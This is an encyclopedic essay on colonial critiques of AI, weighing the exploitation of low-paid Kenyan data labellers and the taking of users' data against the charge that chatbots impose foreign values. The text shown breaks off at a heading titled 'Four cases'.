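# Economic exploitation and imposed values in colonial critiques of AI

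## What colonial critics of AI object to

Colonial critics of AI argue that the making or spread of artificial intelligence continues, repeats or resembles colonialism. Scholars of computing began to link their field to colonial history around 2010, and writers in law, media studies and philosophy have since extended the criticism to data, algorithms and chatbots. Most of these critics object both that the industry profits from people in poorer countries and that its products spread the outlook of richer ones.

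ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, can illustrate both economic exploitation and imposed values. Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), published in TIME magazine, reported that OpenAI used outsourced workers in Kenya, who earned less than two dollars an hour, to make the chatbot less toxic. The workers had to read graphic accounts of child sexual abuse, murder and torture, according to *Kenyans paid $2 per hour to make ChatGPT less toxic* (2023), a summary of the investigation in the Kenyan newspaper The Star. Suppose that a woman in Addis Ababa asks the same chatbot whether to take a job abroad or stay and look after her parents. The reply treats the choice as hers alone and dwells on her personal fulfilment, but in her family such a decision belongs to the whole household. She objects to advice that assumes a foreign outlook, though nobody has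 underpaid her.

The separation objection holds that the worker and the user suffer different wrongs that need different remedies. The worker suffers exploitation, meaning that someone takes unfair advantage of her. The user suffers value imposition, meaning that someone subjects her to values that she had no say in and cannot reasonably avoid or change. On this view, calling both wrongs "colonial" hides the difference and makes it harder to see how to remedy either one.

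### Colonialism and coloniality

Colonialism is rule over one people by another. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) lists its historical features as the seizure of territory, the exploitation of nature and labour, and direct control of social structures. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (Mollema, 2024) uses a shorter definition from the philosopher Daniel Butt: domination, cultural imposition and exploitation. Both complaints about the chatbot, economic exploitation and imposed values, fit this definition, so critics who make them together are using the word in its ordinary sense. The definition doesn't settle whether a practice with only one of the three features counts as colonialism.

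Coloniality, a term that goes back to the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, is the pattern of power over labour, culture and knowledge that is said to outlast colonial rule. After colonial administrators left Kenya, for example, English kept its status in the classroom, and the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o saw displacing it as part of decolonisation. Mohamed and colleagues distinguish territorial decolonisation, which dissolves colonial rule, from structural decolonisation, which tries to undo the habits of economics, language and thought that colonial rule left behind.

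The distinction between colonialism and coloniality matters for AI because no AI company governs a colony. Critics who speak of colonialism in the strict sense therefore have to explain what takes the place of a governor and an army, while those who speak of coloniality have to show that today's arrangements descend from colonial ones and do not just resemble them.

### The main strands

One line of criticism, represented by Kwet's *Digital colonialism*, centres on control of technology. Kwet defines digital colonialism as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. This domination is based on ownership of software, hardware and network connectivity. Much as European empires owned ports and railways, a handful of mostly American corporations now own the cloud servers and the main operating systems, and own or lease strands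 of the undersea cables.

Kwet describes two mechanisms that keep poorer countries dependent. Free software licences once let anyone study and change a program, but users can't do this when the program runs on a corporation's own servers, whatever the licence permits. Data also concentrates, because the firm with the most data can build the best AI service, which attracts more users, who supply still more data. His main example is schooling in South Africa, where Microsoft held contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments and trained teachers to use its products. Pupils who spend years with one company's software may go on preferring it, and some will become the country's programmers. Kwet also counts low-paid work labelling material for AI systems as part of the same unequal division of labour. He says much less about the products' moral outlook.

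Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, make that gap one of their objections to Kwet. They use the term data colonialism for the appropriation of human life through data. Some earlier writers had used the phrase as a metaphor, but Couldry and Mejias mean it literally. They argue that when firms turn aspects of people's lives into data for profit, they seize a new kind of resource, much as the early colonisers seized land, and so begin a new stage of colonialism. In their view, this can happen wherever people live, in London as well as in Lagos, and it has two centres of power, China and the West.

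The media scholars Segura and Waisbord replied that today's data practices lack the brutal physical violence of conquest and that "data extractivism" would describe them better. Couldry and Mejias answer that colonisers always used many methods, including legal and scientific ones, and that the constant element was a claim by a few, in the name of universal reason, to the world's economic and cognitive resources. This is a somewhat convincing answer to a definition based on violence alone, but it makes the concept very broad. If anyone with a phone can be a subject of data colonialism, the term by itself does not identify who suffers most, and Couldry and Mejias have to add that the consequences are especially bad where the new appropriation overlaps with the legacy of the old.

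*Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) makes an argument in which place is essential. It describes technology companies importing their products, and the values built into them, into African countries with little scrutiny. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was mapping the population density of most of the continent from satellite images and population data. Birhane objects to this project on both economic and cultural grounds, arguing that the company treated people and their movements as free material and assumed the authority to decide what counted as knowledge about Africa's population. She raises the same objections to lenders that judge borrowers by their browsing history, likes and locations, and to the builders of health and lifestyle applications, who get to decide what a "correct" body or diet is.

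Some of Birhane's evidence concerns poor fit more than imposed values. She reports that mammography has worked in rich countries but does little to reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. She says self-examination and examination by a clinician serve women better there. This is a strong reason to examine a tool before importing it, but it does not show a clash of values, since women in Lagos and Boston may both want screening to help them survive. Her figures on dependence, such as the estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of its software, are part of the economic complaint, though she argues that dependence also stifles approaches with other values.

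She objects to a business model, not to AI itself or even to AI developed in the West. As a contrast, she points to a tool for diagnosing disease in cassava plants that a Kenyan researcher and her team developed. In later work with Esther Mwema, she examined hardware, as Kwet does. Mozilla Foundation's *Proposed Undersea Cables in Africa Exemplify Digital Colonialism* summarises their paper on two cable projects, which would let Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet own the infrastructure that carries up to 95% of Africa's internet traffic.

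Mohamed, Png and Isaac write from closer to the industry: two of them worked at the AI company DeepMind when they published. They address people who build AI systems and offer decolonial theory as a way of foreseeing harm. They sort the harms of what they call algorithmic coloniality under three headings:

- Oppression means that automated systems extend the unjust subordination of one social group and the privileging of another. Predictive policing that learns from records of discriminatory policing is an example.
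- Exploitation means that the industry takes advantage of people, often already marginalised ones, by unfair or unethical means and for its own lopsided benefit. The authors place data labelling here, and also the testing of unfinished systems in countries with weak safeguards. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica developed its tools on the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017, with the intention of using them later in the United States and Britain.
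- Dispossession means that certain policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority and deprive the majority of them. Here the authors discuss who writes the rules for AI. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a 2019 declaration on international data flows because, in their view, it did not reflect their priorities.

These headings divide the subject differently from the separation objection. Value imposition has no heading of its own. The power of rich countries to set norms falls under dispossession, next to the loss of assets, and biased classifiers fall under oppression. In other respects, the paper qualifies its framework carefully. It concedes that data labelling also brings income and flexible work, and it warns that dividing the world into centre and periphery can reduce real lives to a binary of the powerful and the oppressed.

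Mollema prefers the term "AI colonialism", which covers domination and oppression through AI systems as well as taking the data that feeds them. Mollema objects that AI colonialism strengthens digital capitalism, damages the environment, and imposes Western ways of knowing.

### What scholars mean by "digital colonialism"

With so many overlapping terms, two critics can agree that AI is colonial and mean quite different things. In *Colonialismo digital* (July 2026, in the Spanish journal *Arbor*), García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo tried to clarify one of the terms with a scoping review, which maps how researchers have treated a topic without pooling their results into one estimate. In spring 2025 they searched ten databases for "digital colonialism" and its Spanish equivalent in academic work from 2001 onwards. The search returned 1,175 records, 631 after they removed duplicates.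 They read 132 in full and kept 51, all from 2015 or later.

The paper finds three uses of the term, which differ in who colonises whom and in how they relate the present to past colonial rule.

| Use | Who colonises | Who is colonised | Relation to historical colonialism | The reviewers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical | Technology corporations | Users of technology | A parallel only | Say "data extractivism" |
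| Sequential | Technology corporations | States and institutions | A new stage, with a new map of power | Say "digital coloniality" |
| Continuist | Former colonial or other dominant powers | Historically colonised countries | The same domination, continued through technology | Keep "digital colonialism" |

Under the sequential use of the term, even Spain, once an imperial centre, can become a digital colony. The continuist use rules that out because it ties the term to the old division between North and South. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo favour the continuist use because they consider it more historically accurate. They object that the metaphorical use strips colonialism of its racial history and reduces it to the taking of things, which leaves out control over knowledge.

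Some works do not fit the classification neatly. The reviewers cite one article by Couldry and Mejias under the metaphorical use, a label the two reject, and another under the continuist use. Their claim that data extraction opens a new stage of colonialism seems to fit the sequential use better. The reviewers also cite Birhane under the metaphorical use for her remarks on the language of "data mining", although her subject is Africa's subordination to Western firms. The reviewers acknowledge limits to their sample. Researchers based in the global North led 36 of the 51 studies, and the search covered only English and Spanish and found no scholars or activists based in North Africa or in much of Asia. The reviewers also left "data colonialism" out of the search terms to keep the field manageable.

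Their advice on names would clear up only part of the confusion described in the separation objection. "Data extractivism" isolates an economic complaint, the taking of data. But the continuist use, which keeps the old name, still puts the international division of digital labour and Western dominance in knowledge production under one label, as linked conflicts within a single system. A critic could follow the advice exactly and still leave open whether the Kenyan worker and the woman in Addis Ababa have the same grievance.

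### How an AI model acquires values

The complaint about values depends on the fact that a chatbot's answers reflect choices people made while building it. Here, a model's "values" are regularities in its output, such as what it recommends, refuses and presents as normal. They come from training text, human ratings, written rules of conduct and ratings by another AI.

Values first enter a language model through its training text. The model is a very large collection of numbers, which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model is as good as it can get at predicting the next word in passages from websites, books and other writing. The finished model tends to reproduce the assumptions that were common in those passages. If most of them describe a wedding as the union of two people who chose each other, the model will usually answer questions about weddings with the same assumption. Text from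 societies that write a great deal online, in widely used languages, has the most influence.

Developers filter out passages of training text that they do not want the model to learn from. TIME described how people label examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and a separate program learns from the labels to detect such material in new text. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) reported OpenAI's confirmation that the Kenyan workers had helped to develop a tool of this kind. A detector can remove passages from the training text, which changes what the model learns, or block a chatbot's answers before anyone sees them, which leaves the model unchanged. Either way, it applies somebody's judgement of what is toxic, and that judgement can be wrong. Mohamed and colleagues mention hate-speech detectors that marked Black and queer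 vernacular as toxic.

A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so the company next trains it on human ratings. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a data worker, called a rater, chooses the better one. From many thousands of these choices, a second model learns to score answers. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. In the usual formula, a one-point gap means a 73% chance. The company then trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores. This can magnify a majority preference. If seven in ten raters prefer one style of advice, the chatbot may learn to give that style nearly every time. The raters also usually follow the company's instructions about what makes an answer good.

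Companies also write rules of conduct for their models. These may tell a model to stay neutral on contested political questions, refuse help with weapons, or respect a user's right to make her own decisions. Developers turn the rules into training material, for example by collecting answers that follow them, and can also place instructions before each conversation, where the user does not normally see them. Such a rule may have shaped the advice given to the woman in Addis Ababa. "Respect the user's autonomy" sounds neutral to the people who wrote it, but it leads directly to advice that treats the decision as hers alone.

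Finally, another AI can do the rating. The company gives a model two answers and a written principle, such as "choose the less harmful answer", and uses its choices in place of a human rater's. This is faster and cheaper, and it spares people some disturbing reading. Human choices still shape the process, because the judging model was shaped by its own training text and earlier raters, and the company's staff decide which principles it applies.

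## Economic exploitation: low-paid data work and the taking of data

To exploit someone in the moral sense is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) contrasts this with a chess player exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence. Exploitation can leave the victim worse off, as slavery does, or better off. Philosophers have mostly debated exchanges in which both sides gain, because force, fraud and theft are wrong whether or not they count as exploitation. Paid data work, in which people label, rank, write or filter material for AI systems, is often one of these harder cases. People apply for the jobs because they need the money, so a critic has to explain what is wrong with a bargain the worker wanted.

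### The Sama contract

OpenAI's contract with Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Nairobi, is a widely cited example of low-paid data work. It ran from late 2021 to early 2022, so its wages are not a guide to current pay. Perrigo reported in TIME that the most junior labellers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, depending on whether they met their targets. Kenya sets minimum wages by occupation, and this was 5% to 13% less than the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time, which was $1.52 an hour. The true gap was probably smaller, because governments usually state minimum wages before tax.

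Perrigo also reported that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling, about nine times the junior workers' take-home pay. Sama replied that this rate also had to cover infrastructure, staff benefits and supervisors' wages. Every subcontractor has such costs, but the reply does not show how much of the remaining money was profit, or whether either company could have paid the workers more.

### Three accounts of unfair advantage

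Calling pay unfair requires some idea of fair pay. The simplest is that both sides should gain equally, but this test can misidentify who is being exploited. Suppose an employer gains $10 from each hour of a worker's labour, the worker could just survive on $2 an hour, and the employer pays her $3. Together they gain $8 an hour, of which the employer keeps $7, so the test implies that the employer is exploiting her. But suppose a hiker lost in the desert pays a passer-by $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets nearly all the gain from the sale, so the test implies that she is exploiting the seller.

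The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer compared the actual price with the price a fair market would produce. In such a market, sellers and buyers compete, neither side knows something important that the other doesn't, and neither can use undue pressure. The seller in the desert exploits the hiker because he charges a price that only her desperation makes possible.

Real markets for data work differ from Wertheimer's in several ways. According to AI Now Institute's *Why AI Needs Ethics from Below*, platforms rarely tell annotators how anyone will use the data, so a worker can't tell whether her labels are for a student project or for a product on sale worldwide. Some buyers also discriminate by country. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Freelancer, a website for design, writing and similar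 projects. Latin American applicants there were 42% less likely to win projects from employers in Spain, and workers from Spain earned 16% more than they did.

Removing these defects might not raise pay much. Millions of people with a phone or laptop can label pictures, so the competitive price of that work may be low. Wertheimer accepted that a price could be unjust without being exploitative, but this will not satisfy someone who thinks $1.32 an hour is too little whatever the market.

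Ruth Sample argued in a 2003 book that a person who profits from dealing with someone in need fails to respect her if he neglects what she requires for her well-being, or if he takes advantage of an injustice she has suffered. An employer should therefore pay at least enough to cover basic needs. For the Kenyan labellers, that would mean the cost of rent, food and medical care in Nairobi, including care for the effects of reading about child abuse all day. It would not matter that other employers paid less. Colonial critics can also use her point about injustice. If colonial rule left Kenyans poor, a company that profits from their poverty takes advantage of that injustice, even though it had no part in it.

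Her standard is harder to apply to very small jobs than to a nine-hour shift at Sama. Someone who buys an apple from a stall cannot owe the stallholder a year's living, or perhaps even a day's. A researcher who pays a stranger on an online platform for thirty seconds of labelling is in much the same position, because the worker's income depends on many buyers, none of whom knows the total.

In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, Vrousalis (2013) argues that A economically exploits B when the two stand in a systematic relationship in which A uses B's economic vulnerability to take B's labour or its fruits. Market prices and basic needs are not central to this account. For example, if A owns a well and B has no other access to water, B is vulnerable and A has power over B. Vrousalis considers it a form of domination for A to use that power to enrich himself, because it shows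 disrespect for B as an equal. This can happen even when the distribution of gains is not unfair.

In data work, companies usually own the platforms, the computing equipment and the finished models, and workers depend on them for wages. Williams and colleagues describe online workers in Vietnam who escaped this kind of dependence by winning enough trust from their clients to leave the platform and deal with them directly. The workers reported that their yearly earnings rose from $20,000 to $40,000. They were well-paid freelancers, not labellers, but labellers also depend on a company between them and the client.

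The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that a sandwich seller also profits from a customer's hunger, and nobody minds if the price is fair. Vrousalis (2016) replied that Arneson's fairness-based account misses real cases of exploitation and treats exploitation as merely a by-product of unfairness. Data work raises another difficulty for Vrousalis's definition, under which OpenAI may well exploit its highly paid engineers too, since it owns the equipment and keeps what they make. To explain why a data labeller has a much stronger complaint, one has to mention her low pay or unmet needs, which are Wertheimer's and Sample's concerns. Susser, in *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, counts taking advantage of someone as wrong if it is either unfair or degrading. This mixed view suits data work best, because some workers complain mainly about money and others about how their employers treat them.

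### Whether a bad job can be worse than no job

Imagine that a labelling job in Nairobi pays twice what a woman earns by selling vegetables, and that she knows what the work involves. If the company could easily pay more, many people would say that it exploits her. Yet a company that never opened an office in Nairobi would have done nothing for her at all, and few people would accuse it of anything. Berkey, in *The Exploitation of Work*, sets out this defence of low-paid employment in steps. For the labelling job, they run as follows:

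1. The company would do no wrong by not hiring her.
2. She accepts the job voluntarily and gains from it.
3. A voluntary deal that benefits both sides cannot be morally worse than no deal at all.
4. Hiring her on these terms is therefore no worse than not hiring her.
5. An act that is no worse than a permissible act is itself permissible.
6. The company may therefore hire her on these terms.

Philosophers call the third step the non-worseness claim. Wertheimer, who named it, rejected it, and most theorists of exploitation also doubt it. But it is hard to dismiss, because anyone who cares about the woman's welfare and choices should hesitate to prefer that she keep selling vegetables.

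Critics of the claim usually appeal to fairness. Berkey illustrates their point by putting an employer's welfare at 100 and a worker's at 10. A deal raises the employer to 110 and the worker to 12, so both gain, but the employer gains five times as much. On the fairness view, the employer had no duty to make a deal, but once he made one, he had to make it fair. Similarly, nobody has to invite guests to dinner, but a host who does must not serve them spoiled food.

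Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher who defends some sweatshop employment, finds it odd that someone who already does more than morality requires should take on extra burdens as a result. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, replies that both sides agree the worker benefits. Someone who thinks only welfare and free choice matter will accept the non-worseness claim, but someone who thinks fairness also matters has no reason to. He also separates what the employer may do from what outsiders should do about it. If a boycott would only close the Nairobi office, outsiders might do better to leave it alone, even though the employer wrongs the staff. Critics of data work can use this distinction to condemn the pay without wanting the jobs to leave Kenya.

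Ferguson (2024) makes an argument in *Exploitation's grounding problem* that is more troublesome for the critics. He grants that unfair pay would ordinarily wrong the worker, but argues that her valid consent removes the wrong, much as a boxer's consent means that a punch in the ring is not an assault. People are free to buy lottery tickets or give their money away, though they get a poor return or none, and Ferguson sees no reason to treat an unfair wage differently. If he is right, low pay is wrongful exploitation only when something also invalidates the worker's consent. The candidates he examines include fraud, pressure and coercion.

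One reply is that morality, like a minimum-wage law, might give the worker an entitlement she cannot sign away. Ferguson doubts that her interests could justify this. Fair pay serves her better than unfair pay, but unfair pay serves her better than no job, so the same interests would seem to give her a right to be hired by the company. But he considers one worker at a time. If every applicant may waive fair pay, an employer can hire only those who do, and the freedom to waive it will benefit them little. How much a ban on unfair pay helps depends on the market. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rescuer with no competitors, who might offer a reasonable price if the law forbade an exorbitant one. Where employers compete hard and have no money to spare, the same ban might end the work.

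The assumption that the company may decline to hire can also be challenged. Berkey reports that some philosophers think companies that can help very poor people at little cost may not refuse all dealings with them. A narrower objection applies to AI. OpenAI did not owe a job to any particular Kenyan, but it wanted somebody to label its material, so its contract is more naturally compared with a better-paid contract with the same people than with no contract at all. That comparison favours the critics only if higher pay would not have sent the work to another country.

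### Pay, pride and injury

Whether data work makes people better off depends on their alternatives and on what the work does to them. Those who defend data work as a form of development argue that it pays more than the local alternatives, and some of the best evidence for this concerns Sama. In a three-year randomised trial in Nairobi, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action compared people who received training and a place in Sama's hiring pool with people who received only the training. Williams and colleagues summarise the result as lower unemployment and higher average monthly earnings for people in the hiring pool. Because people were assigned at random, the difference is unlikely to have arisen from abler people choosing Sama, so the trial is good evidence that access to these jobs raised incomes. It does not show whether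 the pay was fair, and average earnings do not measure what it is like to read descriptions of child abuse for weeks.

Williams and colleagues also surveyed 100 online workers, half of them women, in 16 Latin American and Caribbean countries. They recruited the workers through Toloka, a platform that distributes small paid tasks. The workers were proud of their work, their families admired them for it, and they saw it as a step towards financial and professional independence. They also felt isolated from one another and doubted the quality of other people's work. These answers counter accounts that present data workers only as victims. But the sample averages about six people per country, and people who had already given up the work in disgust were unlikely to be on the platform.

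Williams and colleagues also review research that makes it harder to tell who gains. Some women in India did crowd work but the earnings went straight to their husbands, so the household was richer but perhaps not the worker. Venezuelans who had moved to neighbouring countries turned to online tasks because employers there would not accept them without local qualifications, and many Venezuelans logged in at any hour to catch the better-paid jobs. A defender of the platforms can correctly say that they gave these workers an income when nobody else would, but Vrousalis could cite the same fact as evidence of the workers' vulnerability. The fact that a job is better than the alternatives is therefore weak evidence against exploitation, because bad alternatives make people exploitable.

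Workers in Kenya describe much worse conditions. Susser quotes an open letter that technology workers there sent to President Biden in May 2024, which describes watching murder, rape and child abuse, "often for more than 8 hours a day", in many cases for under two dollars an hour. The letter was part of a campaign and does not show how common these conditions are. There is more systematic evidence about moderators who removed violent and sexual posts from Facebook, work that Sama also did in Nairobi under contract to Meta, Facebook's owner. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. That December, lawyers for 185 former moderators gave a Nairobi court medical reports in which a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. Because they were all claimants in a lawsuit and there was no comparison group,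 the reports do not establish how common the illness is among moderators in general. Labelling text may also affect people less than watching video does.

A company cannot use the non-worseness claim to defend its treatment of workers with such injuries, because the claim covers only deals that leave the worker better off. If a recruiter also concealed what the job involved, the worker did not accept it voluntarily in the relevant sense. Berkey classes these wrongs as harm and deception, which can be explained without a theory of exploitation. The theory matters for workers who are underpaid but unhurt and somewhat better off financially.

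It is not always clear who should have paid the data workers more. Muldoon and Wu (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* that the AI industry concentrates stable, well-paid jobs in Western technology hubs and exports precarious, low-paid and dangerous ones to countries where most of the world's people live. A contractor that raises wages may lose the contract. Berkey notes that many philosophers who explain exploitation in terms of fairness would excuse an employer that could not stay in business if it paid more. But they can still blame a client that drives the price down. Sama's client was paying $12.50 an hour and could probably have insisted that the labeller receive more than $1.44 of it.

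### Consent to the taking of data

Unlike data workers, people whose posts, photographs and recordings help to train AI systems usually receive no wage, and many don't know that they have contributed anything. Couldry and Mejias call this a data grab, from which corporations benefit more than the people whose lives supply the data. Defenders of the business model answer that people agreed to the terms and get search engines and social networks free of charge. This resembles the non-worseness argument, applied to data instead of labour.

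Nguyen (2024), in *From Bloody Hell to Landless Empire*, argues that users do not validly consent to giving up their data. His title refers to the British East India Company, a private business that ruled much of India and by 1800 had an army of about 260,000, more than twice the size of Britain's own. Nguyen thinks that data companies may be colonial powers even without an army, because they exploit people who cannot escape them. He argues that people have no reasonable alternative to using the internet and some social media, since they need them to follow politics or even to pay taxes, and using these services means giving up data. In his view, agreeing to something without a reasonable alternative is not meaningful consent, just as handing a wallet to a mugger is not making a gift. He concludes that the companies that profit from users' data exploit them.

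The comparison with a mugger overlooks that consent can be valid even without a reasonable alternative. A patient whose only hope is an operation can still validly consent to it. If a lack of alternatives always invalidated consent, it would also invalidate the labeller's agreement to take a job she badly needs, along with many other contracts that poor people make. Unlike the mugger, the surgeon did not create the danger and asks for nothing beyond what the treatment requires. A social media company falls somewhere between the two. It did not create people's need to communicate, but it may attach conditions that the service does not require, since it could deliver a message without using it to train a model.

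Drivers who deliver parcels for Amazon's contractors face a condition of this kind. According to an article from the Social Science Research Council, they must sign consent forms from Netradyne, a maker of vehicle cameras, to get the job. Their driving then helps to build three-dimensional maps for future vehicles, but they are not paid for this and have no say in whether the mapping goes ahead. Neither the job description nor the form mentions that they are training AI. Even someone who shares Ferguson's confidence in consent could doubt the drivers' consent, because they are under pressure and lack information they need.

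Nguyen's argument works better for some kinds of data than for others. Suppose a retired nurse in Accra keeps a public web page about treating burns at home, and a company copies it to train a chatbot. She had a good alternative, which was not to publish, and nobody asked for her consent to the training, so there is no agreement to invalidate. The dispute is about what publication permits. Anyone who posts a page accepts that strangers will read it, learn from it and perhaps earn money from what they learn. It is much less clear that she also accepts its use as training data, especially if she wrote it before chatbots were common. To show that the company wronged her, a critic needs to argue that her permission did not extend to training or that she is owed a share of the profits.

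A social media account fits the argument better. A tailor in Mombasa whose customers all order through one messaging app can't leave it without losing them, and a rival app is no use to her if they aren't on it. The argument is weaker for a student who keeps an extra account for jokes. Nguyen moves from the need for the internet to the need for services that extract data, but that step holds only for some people and some services. He is most persuasive about facial recognition, which is hard to avoid without staying out of public places.

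Facebook's Free Basics programme offered limited free internet access in 28 African countries, a real benefit to people who lacked alternatives. Nguyen is suspicious of it because it also let Facebook extract data from marginalised communities and run experiments on them. A defender can argue that people with no other access were better off with the programme, and that Facebook had no duty to connect anyone. The fairness reply can be made here too, because Facebook may owe fair terms to the people it deals with even if it owes nothing to those it doesn't.

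Recordings of an endangered language raise different questions. In a hypothetical case, the last forty fluent speakers let a linguist record them for a dictionary and some schoolbooks, and an archive later puts the recordings online. A company uses them to develop speech software, which it sells to the local school, among other customers. The speakers could easily have refused the linguist, so Nguyen's premise about alternatives does not hold here. Their consent was valid, but it covered only the dictionary and schoolbooks. Their grandchildren, who also have an interest in the language, never had a chance to agree or refuse. If the school needs the software to keep the language in use and nobody else sells any, the company is in the position of Vrousalis's well owner, and the speakers' own labour helped to make the software it sells.

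### What is lost when data is copied

Copying data, unlike seizing land, leaves the original where it was. Economists call land a rival good, meaning that one person's use gets in the way of another's. A family could no longer plant a field that colonisers had seized, but the speakers of the endangered language still have their recordings after a company copies them, and the extra copies may even help the language survive. In this respect, data collection differs from both theft and the land grab, although Nguyen suggests that "stealing" might be a better word than "extracting", and Couldry and Mejias compare the data grab with the land grab.

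Exploitation does not require that kind of loss. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a deal can leave a person better off than no deal would and still worse off than a fair deal would. The speakers keep their recordings but lack the payment that a fair agreement would have brought. The size of that payment depends on how much their recordings contributed to the product. A chatbot trained on billions of pages would be almost as good without the nurse's page, so her fair share of the revenue might be less than the cost of sending it to her, but the speech software could not exist without the forty speakers. An economic complaint about copying is therefore much stronger for small, irreplaceable collections than for ordinary web pages, unless the people who wrote those pages make their claim together.

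Copying can also make the original worth less to its maker. A translator whose published work helps train translation software still has all her translations, but she may lose clients to the software. Competition alone does not wrong her, and she would have no complaint against a younger translator who had learned by reading her books. Her complaint is that the software company used her work without asking or paying, on a scale no reader could match. People disagree about whether that difference is large enough to matter morally. The best reason for thinking so is that the copy competes with the original.

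When personal data is taken, the person also loses the power to keep it private. Couldry and Mejias give the example of a woman whose fitness app sells her records to other companies, with unknown effects on her health insurance premiums. She still has the records, but she can't withhold them from the insurer and has no practical way to recall the copies, and she loses money if her premium rises.

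### Exploitation without a dispute over values

The charge that the Kenyan labellers were exploited does not depend on whose values the chatbot's answers reflect. If Sama had employed the same people at the same wage to outline potholes in photographs for a road-repair program, the questions about competition, basic needs and power over the worker would have been the same, and so would most of the answers. That work would have done less damage to the workers' mental health, but the damage came from the passages they had to read, not from the chatbot's values.

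The same holds for the taking of data. If the tailor in Mombasa had no real choice about the terms of her messaging app, the company does not make her consent valid by training a model whose moral views she shares. The speakers of the endangered language have a claim to payment even if the software only turns speech into text.

Some workers have moral reasons to care what their work is used for. An annotator who opposes war might refuse to label aerial photographs if she knew they would help guide weapons, and a client who hides that purpose takes the choice away from her. The client wrongs her by preventing her from acting on her own values, and this would be just as serious if the finished system expressed no values. A rater whose judgements shape a chatbot's answers might also want a say in how it treats its users, but that demand is separate from fair pay, since a well-paid rater could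 make it too.

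## Value imposition: when an AI system forces values on people

A person can object to an AI system's values without having worked on the system or supplied any of its data. The woman in Addis Ababa who asked a chatbot about a job abroad objects to advice that treats a household's decision as hers alone. Yet people get advice that clashes with their values all the time, from newspapers, in-laws and doctors on television, and most of it wrongs nobody. To say that someone imposes values through an AI system is a more serious charge, and it requires three conditions:

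1. The values trace to some party's choices.
2. The people affected had no say in those choices.
3. They cannot reasonably avoid the values or change them.

The first condition identifies who is responsible, and that party need not have intended the result. If a company trains a model on whatever text is cheapest to collect, notices that the model treats marriage for love as the norm, and releases it anyway, it has made a choice, even if nobody on its staff has an opinion about marriage. But nobody makes a choice when a translation into English loses some of the original's respectful tone because English has no polite word for "you".

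Having a say means having some real influence over a decision, for example through a vote or an appeal that can change the outcome. People can have a say without getting their way, as when someone votes against a smoking ban and loses. A comment form that nobody has to read gives people almost no say.

Whether people can reasonably avoid an AI system depends on how hard it is to leave. Switching from one free chatbot to another takes a minute, though it may not help much if a few firms supply them all. A patient who dislikes the software at the only clinic in her district can't easily go elsewhere. Unlike a patient, an organisation with engineers can change a system that it can't avoid. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) describes how Jacaranda Health took Llama 2, a model that its maker let others download, and trained it further on Kiswahili text and on questions about health and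 farming in East Africa.

Together, the second and third conditions describe a form of domination, which means being subject to another's power without an effective way to check it. Varshney quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel's warning that building AI on a single moral doctrine would impose values on people who disagree with it and could lead to domination. The definition leaves open whether imposition is ever justified. A company whose model refuses to help build a bomb applies a value to a would-be bomber who had no say in it, and few people would object. But when all three conditions hold, whoever chose the values owes the people affected a justification, and can't simply tell them they are free to go elsewhere.

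### Influence, error and dislike

A novelist or a teacher can change someone's values without imposing anything, because the reader can close the book and the pupil can argue. A chatbot that makes a good case for moving abroad influences the woman in Addis Ababa in the same way. Influence is harder to distinguish from imposition when it works because she doesn't notice it. She can reject an argument, but she is less likely to resist an unstated assumption in the reply about who makes the decision.

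Statistical bias is consistent error in one direction, measured against some target. A program that transcribes women's speech less accurately than men's is biased, but its makers and users agree about what a good transcript is. Deciding which errors to tolerate is a value judgment. The developers of a hate-speech detector may prefer deleting too much to deleting too little, while the people whose slang it deletes may prefer the opposite.

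Poor performance can look like a clash of values, especially in a language or region that developers have neglected. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation in Washington, notes that AI systems lack information about which medical treatments are available in different communities and which ways of resolving conflicts are locally acceptable. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the developers would call the answer a mistake by their own standards. They would if a chatbot recommended a drug that no pharmacy in the district stocks. They might see nothing wrong with advising someone to take a neighbour to court in a village where elders normally mediate, and in that case the disagreement is about values.

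Whether users dislike an AI system is weak evidence of whether it imposes values on them. People complain about a chatbot's chatty tone without having been wronged, and they can be content with values that others imposed on them. Varshney cites the scholar Shyam Ranganathan's account of how colonisation led Hindus in India to understand their own tradition through a Western frame. If surveyed, they might have expressed little dissatisfaction.

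### Four cases

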